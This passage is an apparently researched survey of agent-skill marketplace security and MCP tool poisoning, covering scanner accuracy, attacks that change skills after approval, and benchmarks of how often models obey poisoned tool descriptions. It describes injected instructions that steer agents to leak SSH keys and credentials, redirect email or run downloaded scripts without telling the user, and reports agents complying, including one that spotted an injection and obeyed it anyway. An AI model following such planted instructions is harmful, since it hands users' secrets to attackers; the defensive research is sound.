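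A language model can instead check SKILL.md and the scripts together for actions that don't fit the skill's advertised purpose. Opening network connections and running commands is normal for a deployment tool, for example, but usually unnecessary for a document formatter. This method is closer to human review and can catch an attack written entirely in prose. It is slower, taking roughly 7 to 97 seconds per skill in the same tests, and it has to guess at intent.

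The fourth method is to run the skill in isolation and watch what it does. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspect skills in a container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and allowed 60 seconds per run. They triggered each skill three to five times with different inputs, using its documented entry points and requests that a language model had written to match its description. Monitoring tools logged network connections, file access and calls to the operating system.

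Running a skill produces better evidence than reading it, but suspicious behavior doesn't prove malicious intent. Of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in the containers, the two reviewers confirmed about one in five as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools for security testing, managing passwords or diagnosing faults.

A test run can also miss malware that waits before acting, or acts only on what looks like a real user's machine. To see how much they had missed, the researchers reread 413 of the 4,130 suspected skills they had not confirmed, and concluded that 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If that is right and holds for all 4,130, it would add about 3,850 malicious skills and raise the rate from 0.16% to about 4%. But nobody saw these triggers do anything, and the paper does not count them in its own total. The 157 confirmed skills are therefore a minimum, and the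 study gives no reliable upper estimate.

Marketplaces combine these methods. OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal after the February discoveries, and ClawHub now runs both VirusTotal and its own scanner, which is based on a language model. Skills.sh shows the verdicts of several outside companies, and SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 rules. A report on skills.sh can confuse anyone who only glances at it. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *performing-malware-hash-enrichment-with-virustotal* (2026), for example, audits a skill that computes the hashes of local files (short fingerprints of their contents) and looks them up on VirusTotal. The audit lists "data exfiltration" and "prompt injection" because the skill contacts an outside service and reads the response, but it rates the skill safe because looking up hashes requires both actions.

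### What the marketplaces' scanners flag

In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These are unlikely to be the true rates of malicious skills, since ClawHub's is four times the rate Koi found there in the middle of a campaign. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore asked whether the scanners agree with each other.

Scanners mostly disagree about which skills to flag. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9%, while Cisco's scanner, which the researchers ran themselves, flagged 16.7%. On skills.sh, the three commercial scanners flagged 13.8%, 7.7% and 3.8%. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five agreed on just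 33.

Because agreement between scanners is low, a user learns little from a single warning, and the label "suspicious" on one marketplace isn't comparable with the same label on another. The warnings may still be correct. Scanners that look for different problems should flag different skills, and a skill that only one of them catches may be dangerous.

False alarms distort the results even more when flags are counted by repository. Scanners flagged 19.3% of individual skills on skills.sh, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories whose skills had over 1,000 installations, the share was 61.4%. Large, popular collections look the most dangerous on this measure because they hold more skills, and each skill is another chance for a false alarm.

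### Checking a skill against its repository

Most scanners check a skill's folder in isolation, though the folder is often part of a larger software project that explains it. For example, a skill that asks for a database password looks odd on its own but is ordinary in a database company's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this context could explain the scanners' warnings.

The researchers started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analysis had rated as high risk, which gave 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository. They drew 3,000 of these at random and were able to download 2,887. They used a language model to compare up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's README with excerpts from up to three other files, and to assess whether the skill matched the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. They combined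 the results with a score for the repository's age, activity and popularity.

Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This percentage comes from a sample of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. It also leaves out ClawHub, where the biggest known campaign took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare.

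The finding supports the view that most alarms are false, though less firmly than the small percentage suggests. The researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but a clean result from so small a sample is still plausible if as many as 15% of the flagged repositories are malicious. Consistency between a skill and its repository also doesn't show that the skill is safe, because an attacker writes both and can make them agree. The fake "improved" skills of the TrojanPony campaign were working copies of real projects, so their contents would have looked consistent too.

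The method is a cheap way to decide what to look at next. It cost about one cent per combination, or a fifth of a cent when the researchers reused parts of earlier requests. A marketplace could check 100,000 flagged skills for less than $1,000.

### Tests with known answers

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious or benign. They can then calculate recall, the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

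Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their pipeline of pattern matching and test runs, against at most 1.1% for Cisco's rule-based scanner. The upper limit for Cisco assumes that its scanner caught every malicious skill. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods because Cisco's figure comes from a collection in which nearly every skill is benign. The 99.6% comes from a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, where a program that flagged everything would reach 50%.

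That set was also easy to classify. Its malicious half came from skills the pipeline had already confirmed as malicious. Its benign half included only skills in which the pipeline had found no suspicious pattern, so it left out the password managers and security tools that are hard to tell apart from malicious skills. The marketplaces reviewed the 157 skills and removed all of them, which is better evidence that the verdicts were correct.

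*MalSkillBench* is a harder and much larger test. Guo and colleagues worried that real malicious skills are too alike to test a scanner properly, because 86.3% of their 703 real examples used a fake prerequisite. So they had a language model, altered not to refuse, write new malicious skills covering 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behavior and hiding place. They ran each new skill with a real agent in a sandbox and kept the 3,214 whose attack they could verify. Adding the 703 real skills and 27 from scanner makers' test suites gave 3,944 malicious skills. For benign skills, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded.

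None of the twelve scanner configurations caught a high share of the malicious skills while raising few false alarms. The best overall was a scanner by the software company Sentry that uses both rules and a language model. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. Snyk's scanner flagged only 82 benign skills but caught 28.7% of the malicious ones.

Attacks written in prose were the hardest to detect. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code, 74.8% of those that relied on prompt injection, and 35.8% of those that slanted the agent's answers. Legitimate skills also tell the agent what role to take and what its answers should look like, so detecting a slanted skill requires judging whose interests its instructions serve. Money-radar, the skill that steered its users to affiliate links, posed this problem.

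The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Most of the real ones delivered known malware, and it recognized 99.3% of those, but it caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. A test that used only real attacks from early 2026 would therefore greatly overstate how well antivirus engines protect against attackers who change their method. Artificial attacks spread evenly over 108 categories show what a scanner can miss, but they can also mislead because they don't reflect what users are likely to meet.

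VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate needs similar caution. It flagged just 4 of the 4,000 benign skills, but these were popular skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so a nearly perfect score was to be expected. Across ClawHub as a whole, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged more than a third of skills.

*SKILLLITE*, from September 2026, shows that the design of a scanner can matter as much as the size of its model. Ou and colleagues wanted a scanner that a company could run on its own computers, without sending private code to an outside service. Small language models tended to miss attacks when given a whole skill to read, so the researchers split the work between fixed rules and a small model. The rules first collect every security-relevant action in the folder, without deciding whether it is bad. The model reads SKILL.md and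 lists what a skill with that purpose should need to do. The program then attaches the surrounding code to each action, and the model decides whether the skill's purpose justifies the action.

On *MalSkillBench*, this method caught 86.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5.1% of benign ones. On SkillTrustBench, it caught 96.1% and wrongly flagged 5.0%, but the researchers had excluded 1,014 samples labeled "suspicious", which are presumably the hardest for a reviewer to judge. When they removed the step that compares a skill's actions with its purpose, the share of malicious skills it caught on SkillTrustBench fell to 29.2%.

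Researchers often summarize such results in an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect scanner. *SKILLLITE* scored 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, the highest in a comparison that did not include Sentry's scanner. On a set of 157 real skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and 299 benign ones, it scored 0.807 and missed about a quarter of the malicious skills. On the same set, Cisco's rules alone caught 7.2% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's caught 15.9%.

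### Why most alarms are false

About half the skills in benchmarks are malicious, a much larger share than in marketplaces. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 200 (0.2%) are malicious, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which would be an excellent result compared with the published tests.

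The scanner finds 190 of the 200 malicious skills, but it also flags 5% of the 99,800 benign ones, which is 4,990. Only 190 of its 5,180 alarms, or 3.7%, are correct, even though the scanner is right about 95% of the skills it examines. When the base rate (the share of skills that are malicious) is this low, a small error rate on benign skills produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The table shows the same calculation for scanners from the *MalSkillBench* tests. The figures for *SKILLLITE* come from Ou and colleagues, and the others come from Guo and colleagues.

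| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Alarms per 100,000 skills | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 23,575 | 197 (0.8%) |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 36,737 | 185 (0.5%) |
| *SKILLLITE* | 86.9% | 5.1% | 5,264 | 174 (3.3%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 15,642 | 173 (1.1%) |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2,103 | 57 (2.7%) |
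| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 143 | 43 (30%) |

These figures are only illustrative, because a real marketplace has a different mix of attacks from the benchmark and VirusTotal's row is based on the unusually favorable set of benign skills. Still, the scanner that ranks first on the benchmark would raise far more false alarms than a review team could handle, and the scanners that raise a manageable number would miss most of the attacks in this mix.

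The base rate can change quickly, so a scanner's warning deserves much more trust during an attack than in a quiet month. At the height of ClawHavoc, about 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills with that rate, the scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would raise 15,800 alarms, of which 11,400, or 72%, would be right.

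When few skills are malicious, most of a scanner's alarms can be false, as Workloft, a small firm that runs AI agents, found when it scanned its own. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a September test in which NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 15 of the firm's skills, nearly all of them official plugins from the company that makes the agent. About six weeks later, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, repeated the exercise on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity and found nothing malicious. Seven pointed to real weaknesses, such as an old skill that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms. The scanner flagged some skills for quoting a typical prompt injection to warn the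 agent about it, and flagged the firm's own security scripts for containing the patterns they were meant to block.

### The case for scanning anyway

A scanner with 3.7% precision is useless for deciding on its own whether a skill is malicious, but it can be very useful for choosing which skills to review by hand. In the example above, a reviewer would find one malicious skill in every 500 picked at random, compared with one in every 27 flagged by the scanner. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the whole marketplace would take about 16,700 hours, while reviewing only the flagged skills would take about 860. A small team could realistically do the shorter review, which would uncover 95% of the malicious skills.

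Further filters can reduce the number of skills people have to review. Liu and colleagues' automated steps took about 72 hours on one server and left only 762 skills for people to read. A second scanner that was as accurate as the one in the example but made unrelated mistakes would cut the 5,180 alarms to about 430, of which 180 would be correct. Real scanners do worse than this because the same features mislead several of them. When Guo and colleagues combined tools made for ordinary software packages with tools made for prompt injection, the pairs that caught nearly all malicious skills also flagged most benign ones.

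Some attacks are easy to find in bulk. Liu and colleagues point out that a search for copied text could have removed the 85 templated skills from their largest publisher with very little effort. Signature matching can similarly catch known malware. These scans won't stop a careful attacker, but they block the easiest method, uploading hundreds of near-identical skills. That is a substantial gain, because most confirmed malicious skills come from mass campaigns.

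Snyk recommends that marketplaces hold back any new skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. In its tests, the critical-level checks flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and between 90% and 100% of the confirmed malicious ones. The detection rate for malicious skills is weak evidence, because Snyk had found those skills by reviewing its own scanner's alarms. The result for popular skills is more encouraging, though they are probably tidier than most. On ClawHub, 13.4% of skills had a critical finding. The marketplace gained at least 26,000 skills in March 2026, so at that rate the rule would have sent over 110 a day to human reviewers. A marketplace could afford to pay people to review that many, but volunteers would struggle to keep up.

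When blocking is automatic, false alarms delay honest authors, and users learn to click past warnings. Workloft dealt with this by reviewing the existing findings once and then raising alerts only for new ones. It also scans every skill before installation, and any high or critical finding blocks the installation until somebody has read it. Alfred and Bob tested this gate with ten malicious skills they had written themselves, and it blocked nine. Ten homemade samples can't establish a detection rate, but the test does show that the scanner could stop crude attacks, even though its 276 earlier serious alarms had all been false. A firm that installs a few skills a month can tolerate false alarms on many of them.

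A clean scan doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. Attackers can test their skills against open-source scanning rules before publishing. They can put the harmful part where a scanner doesn't look, delay it until after the test, or fetch it from elsewhere when the skill runs. The result also applies only to the files the scanner checked, and the skill's author may have changed them since. Looking for a scanner on a marketplace is also risky, because the malicious skills that Koi had found by mid-February included fake security scanners.

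## How can a skill turn harmful after it has been approved?

An agent may use a skill months after a marketplace reviewed it. This gap can create what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which someone changes something after a system checks it but before the system uses it. A skill that passed an accurate review can become harmful if a web page it relies on changes, if its author publishes a new version, or if somebody else takes control of the repository that holds it.

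Little is known about how often skills turn harmful after approval. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skill histories on GitHub, notes that earlier research has mostly treated skills as static. Counts of malicious skills usually come from files that researchers collected once, so they miss any skill that was clean at the time and became harmful later.

### Outside pages that change

In June 2026, AIR, the security company that later reported TrojanPony, published a test. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a promotional web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The researchers said the preparation took less than an hour.

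Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the attack from the public files in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. Before the interview, the agent had to read the documentation for Stitch's software kit and treat it as the "ground truth", because the kit was new and still changing. The agent also had to install the kit if it was missing, and it was supposed to handle these details without bothering the user. The documentation's address was at the end of the file, far from these instructions. It contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google.

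Hoppe's main point is that each of these instructions is good advice for a new software kit. An honest author would also want the agent to trust current documentation over its own memory and to spare non-technical users the installation. Only the address in the skill was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know or look up where Google hosts Stitch to notice the error.

AIR then submitted the skill, brand-landingpage, to an existing GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and it was accepted after a few days. GitHub counts stars per repository, so the new skill appeared with all 36,000, which made it look reputable. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

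At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Cisco's scanner, NVIDIA's scanner and those on skills.sh all passed the skill because they examine only the submitted files. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached, about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR published it while launching a managed skill marketplace. AIR's later post, *Plugin4Shell*, says the company "seized control" of these agents. That overstates what the script did, although a script that can send an email address can often read the user's files too. There is stronger evidence for the method than for the number of agents reached. Hoppe found the skill's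 text still in the public collection in September, and The Hacker News notes that others have independently demonstrated the scanners' blind spot for outside links.

This was a researchers' test with no connection to the criminal campaign ClawHavoc. The two are easy to confuse because both kept the harmful step on an outside page.

AIR never altered the skill's files, so scanning them again would not have exposed the attack, and it would have made no difference whether the marketplace hosted the files or linked to them. Copying the documentation into the package at the time of review would have prevented the attack, because the copy would have contained Google's real instructions and agents would have had no reason to visit AIR's page.

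A marketplace could also keep scanning the linked page, which might have caught the swap. But a web server can recognize a scanner and show it something harmless, which is called cloaking. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case that the company Manifold Security found in September. Placeholder domains are stand-in web addresses that people write in examples. Some of these were redirecting visitors to scams, which were observed on Macs, and the redirects were cloaked. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The people who wrote those skills may have done nothing worse than use an address they didn't own.

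### Updates that add malware

A skill's own files can also change. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker, known on GitHub as Karli, who imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. On 2 July 2026, Karli registered a look-alike web address and copied Paperclip's entire source code into a look-alike GitHub organization. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one of them already showed 2,264 installs. Their files were still identical to the originals, so a careful reviewer would have had no reason to reject their contents.

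On 11 July Karli added the same malicious installation guide in seven places in the repository. The guide described Karli's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from Karli's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for credentials, such as the keys developers use to log in to cloud services and other machines, and sent what it found to Karli.

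The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Agents were supposed to open the guide only to install or start Paperclip, and some of the skills led to it only through another skill. Because of this staged loading, anyone who read only SKILL.md would not have seen the malicious command.

The skills appeared on the marketplace's trending list that same day and again later in July. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub took them down within 12 hours of its report, though copies may remain on users' machines. Karli had also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills had stayed up for three weeks. This difference suggests that far fewer people were watching skills than Python packages, though one attacker's experience is weak evidence.

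TechRadar reported this family's 1.7 million downloads in a headline about "victims". Zenity Labs says the number is the sum of the skills' install counters, which do not show unique users, and that it doesn't know how many victims there were.

Judging by the counters, the real number is probably much lower. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, and six times 300,000 is about the total. The pattern was the same on 11 July, when the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600. The most likely explanation is that most people installed the whole set at once and the marketplace counted each of these installations six times. That would make about 300,000 installations.

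The number of people would be lower still, because one person may install a skill on several machines, and an automated build system may install it again every time it runs. Attackers may also have inflated the count. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that skills.sh relies on download reports from its command-line installer. An attacker could write a program to run that installer repeatedly, and 2,264 installs is a lot for a three-day-old copy of someone else's project.

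Not every installation leads to an infection, either. The first users got clean files, and later ones were harmed only if their agent followed the guide or they ran Karli's version of Paperclip. But the counters miss people who turned off reporting or got the files elsewhere. The number of victims was probably far below 300,000, but the published data don't allow a better estimate.

The clean period probably improved the skills' reputation more than it increased the number of infections. Anyone who installed a skill on 5 July kept the harmless version until their next update. People who found it a week later saw a skill that thousands of others seemed to have tried.

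Repeated scanning could have caught this attack if the marketplace had scanned the skill, including its secondary files, after every change. The guide contained instructions for the agent to turn off a security check on the connection, download encoded code, run it and delete it, a combination that simple rules can recognize. Hosting would have made this scanning easier, because the change of 11 July would have reached the marketplace as a new version. Copying outside pages into the package beforehand would not have helped, because Karli wrote the malicious instruction into the skill itself.

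A second scan helps only if the scanner recognizes the attack. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) reports that at least one infected skill from the TrojanPony campaign was still on skills.sh on 26 November, with passes from three independent scans. A user could not tell from these passes whether the scanners had missed the malware or had examined the skill before it contained any.

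Malicious updates don't always come from a skill's author. 自由時報 reports that in November, the TrojanPony attackers used a stolen GitHub access token to put malware into 20 of one developer's repositories, including a programming project with about 3,300 stars. Checking the developer's reputation would have falsely reassured users, because the reputation was real but someone else had added the malware.

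### Repositories that change hands

An attacker can sometimes take over a skill's address without stealing anything. The address of a GitHub repository consists of an account name and a repository name. When the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but it also lets anyone register the old account name. If an attacker registers it and creates a repository with the same name as before, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the attacker's files.

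GitHub retires the names of repositories that had enough downloads before their address changed, but someone else can claim the name of a less popular one. If a marketplace still lists the old address, its users will install whatever the new owner puts there, and the listing will look the same as before.

Holzbauer and colleagues searched for skills that an attacker could hijack in this way. They registered account names that had become free, then typed the old repository names into GitHub's form for new repositories, which showed whether GitHub would allow them. They did not create the repositories, so the redirects kept working. They found seven vulnerable repositories, which affected 121 skills, 77 listed on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. They have kept the account names so nobody else can claim them.

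Most of these skills were obscure. On skills.sh, the median hijackable skill had 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The two indexes pointed to roughly 10,000 repositories at the time, so seven repositories is a very small share. It is also a minimum, because the researchers had to register GitHub accounts by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars. Repositories with fewer stars are probably less likely to have had enough downloads to trigger GitHub's protection.

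AIR reports much larger numbers in its SkillJacking study, published between June and September 2026. It says that takeovers of the underlying repositories hijacked 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents. The indexes had grown enormously since Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data in March, which may explain part of the difference. The average of about 145 agents per skill is believable for little-known skills. But AIR sells protection against such attacks, and if it estimated the number of agents from install counters, that estimate has the same weaknesses as the 1.7 million. AIR also presents the study as a demonstration, so it is better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what criminals have done.

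A skill may tell agents to install a package that has never existed, which leaves the name free for anyone to register. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes registering react-codeshift on npm in January 2026, a name that a language model had made up. People had copied, forked and translated the skill files that mentioned it, until 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it. Eriksen's empty package soon began to receive downloads. An attacker who had registered the name first could have sent those agents malware, even though the skills contained no malicious text for a scanner to find.

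Hosting skills directly is a marketplace's most direct defense against repository takeovers, because a stranger who claims an old GitHub name can't change the marketplace's own copy. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the two indexes switch to hosting. An index that continues to link to repositories could watch for redirects, which reveal a move before anyone claims the repository's old address. Pinning a skill to the reviewed version should also keep out a new owner's changes, though AIR's Plugin4Shell attack bypassed pinning in four major coding agents.

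Repeated scanning is weaker here because it detects a takeover only after the new owner has added something the scanner recognizes, and a patient attacker could leave the files unchanged for weeks. Hosting is also limited, because a hosted skill can still name an outside package, as the react-codeshift case shows. Reviewers therefore also need to check that each package exists and belongs to the publisher they expect.

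### What it costs to freeze a skill

Marketplaces could close most of these gaps by banning outside content and keeping every skill at its reviewed version, but many skills would become less useful. A language model's training doesn't cover later developments, and people often install a skill precisely because they need newer information. For a software kit that changes every few weeks, an old copy of the documentation may contain commands that no longer work. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill. Banning these skills altogether would be harder, since the ban would also rule out the legitimate version of brand-landingpage.

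As a compromise, the marketplace could store a copy of each linked page and update it on a schedule. It could accept small changes automatically and hold back any that tell the agent to install or run something new. The copies would be a few days old, which is recent enough for most documentation. This doesn't work for a skill that looks up prices or today's weather, because the agent needs the live page. Users of those skills have to rely on limits on how the agent may act on what it reads, such as a rule that it must ask before installing software. AIR's skill got around that kind of safeguard by telling the agent not to trouble the user.

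Reviewing skills again after each update may take less work than the size of the marketplaces suggests. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software-engineering skills it examined on ClawHub (969) had only one version, while 12 had more than 20, including one with 72. Some of the frequent releases contained no real changes, so an automatic comparison with the previous version could clear them immediately.

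When a skill changes, reviewers can start with the lines most likely to affect what the agent does. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested how revisions affect coding agents and found that added rules matter mainly when they name a command or file path that the old version didn't mention. The study was about how well skills work, not about security, but Karli's attack fits the finding because it depended on a new command and a new address. A reviewer who checked only for such additions would save a lot of time but miss subtler changes, such as a new sentence that makes the agent favor one company's products.

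Hosting also has drawbacks. Linking helps an index cover far more skills, and corrections reach users as soon as the author makes them. A host that reviews each version delays urgent security fixes along with malicious updates. Still, most skills are small text files that cost little to store, and a short delay seems acceptable if it prevents a stranger from taking over an abandoned listing. However, hosting a skill doesn't secure the outside pages it uses, such as the product list that money-radar fetched.

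Hoppe concludes that the best protection is for people to write their own skills. This prevents a stranger from changing the files later, and it is realistic for a short set of instructions. But a homemade skill can still link to a page that somebody else controls. If a language model writes the skill, it may also include a nonexistent package name that anyone can register, as happened with react-codeshift.

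## How can a tool run by someone else be turned against its users?

People who write all their own skills still need other people's tools, because an agent needs a program to connect it to a commercial mail service or a company's database. That program is often an MCP server, and its operator may be a stranger. A user can freeze a skill's files, but the operator of a remote server can change what the server does between calls without touching the user's machine.

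### What happens in a tool call

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example. Suppose a user connects an agent to a server with this tool and asks about the weather in New York.

Before the model uses a tool, the client (the part of the agent's software that talks to servers) asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, such as get_weather, a plain-language description, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and can describe each one. The client puts all of this into the model's context, along with the tools of every other connected server. The server's operator can hide instructions anywhere in this text, and the model reads them even if it never uses the tool.

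When the model calls get_weather with "New York", the client sends the call to the tool's operator, who can keep the data. A city name reveals little, but a tool that summarizes contracts receives the contracts themselves. The operator can also design the schema to collect more than the job requires, for example by adding a field for notes. The specification recommends that clients show users the inputs before sending them and let users refuse a call, but it doesn't require either.

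The server then does the work, or does something else and reports that the work is done. One attack in *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a server that reports success while it opens a reverse shell. A server can also request more information, such as the user's GitHub username, and the client shows the user a form. A dishonest operator could use these forms for phishing, since the question appears inside an assistant the user trusts. Finally, the result goes into the model's context, which gives the operator another chance to add instructions.

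The operator of any online service can keep its customers' data or lie to them. With MCP, text from the operator can also direct an agent that has access to the user's files and accounts with other companies.

### Instructions hidden in a description

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. Its researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description contained instructions to read Cursor's server settings, which often include credentials, and the user's private SSH key, which logs in to other machines. The agent was supposed to pass both to the tool in an extra input called "sidenote" and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

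Cursor's agent complied. The server couldn't access these files itself, but the agent could read them and send them as ordinary input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. According to the malicious tool's description, all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. The malicious tool never ran, so the log of tool calls listed only the trusted one. A user who noticed the missing email would probably suspect the email server, which had worked correctly. Invariant Labs calls this interference between servers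 "shadowing".

An operator can also wait until a user has approved a harmless tool description and then replace it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The client could detect this by storing a hash of each approved description and comparing it with the hash of the current one. Scanning a marketplace's servers in advance helps less, because the specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different credentials. Even if the operator follows the specification, a scanner may not see the same tools that a paying customer sees.

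### How often models comply

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven setups used frameworks (libraries that programmers use to build agents), and one connected directly to the model. In each combination, the user made a harmless request to an agent that had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a made-up secret.

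The researchers used their own web server as the attacker's address. They counted an attack as successful if the server received a request, or if the agent made a tool call that targeted this address, contained the secret or read the planted file. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs with a valid result (22.9%). The success rate depended far more on the model than on anything else.

| Model | Successful attacks |
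|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions or compared them with earlier ones. With results pooled across models, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups. The rate for Pydantic AI was lower, at 16.6%, mainly because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, and 14 of the attacks happened to reuse a legitimate tool's name. The rate for AG2 was 4.6% because it rarely completed the models' tool calls.

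A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the encouragingly low rates for the newest Claude models suggest. The 45 attacks build on published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that similar ones may have been in some models' training data. An attacker can also choose the wording that works best. Descriptions that presented the theft in Chinese or German as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66% of runs, while instructions in invisible characters never succeeded. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of combinations gave the same result, so an attacker who finds wording that works on one model can expect it to keep working until the model changes.

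A model may also have a low rate because it uses tools badly and fails to carry out the attacker's instructions, rather than because it recognized the attack. This could explain some of DeepSeek-R1's score, but the researchers didn't measure whether the agents could complete the same tasks without poisoning. There is better evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 recognized the attack, since it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but made the attacker's call anyway.

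The overall figure of 22.9% may overstate the damage. Only 255 runs, or 2.8% of the valid ones, verifiably delivered the secret to the attacker's address. Many others called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call without forwarding anything, and some only read the planted file. The share of runs that would have leaked the secret in practice is therefore between 2.8% and 22.9%.

Birhan and colleagues report much higher success rates in *COPEX*, their October 2026 benchmark. Across nine models and 25 types of attack, an average of 64.4% of attempts succeeded. Attacks on GPT-5.5, which both studies tested, succeeded 67.5% of the time, more than five times the rate in the other study. The main reason is probably the choice of attacks. Some of those in *COPEX* happen in the network or in the client's software, where the model can't see them, and one that redirects the connection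 to a different server succeeded every time. *COPEX* also defines "tool poisoning" differently, as fabricated results that get past a security check.

*COPEX* is more useful for its results on tools that change after the user has come to trust them. These attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, 53.3% for GPT-5.5 and 86.7% for Grok 4.3. Each model's rate is based on only 15 trials, so small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that some models can detect a changed tool.

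Older results are a poor guide to these models. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, reported attack success rates of up to 72.8%, but it counted attempted calls, whether or not they ran. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), MCPTox used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. Shaikh and Montaruli did not find this pattern overall. Anthropic's newest models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. They conclude that a developer's investment in safety training probably matters more than a model's size or age.

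Better models don't solve every version of the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined WebMCP, a related system that lets websites offer tools to agents. Newer models resisted misleading descriptions somewhat better than older ones did, but attacks on the way tools are registered still succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on average.

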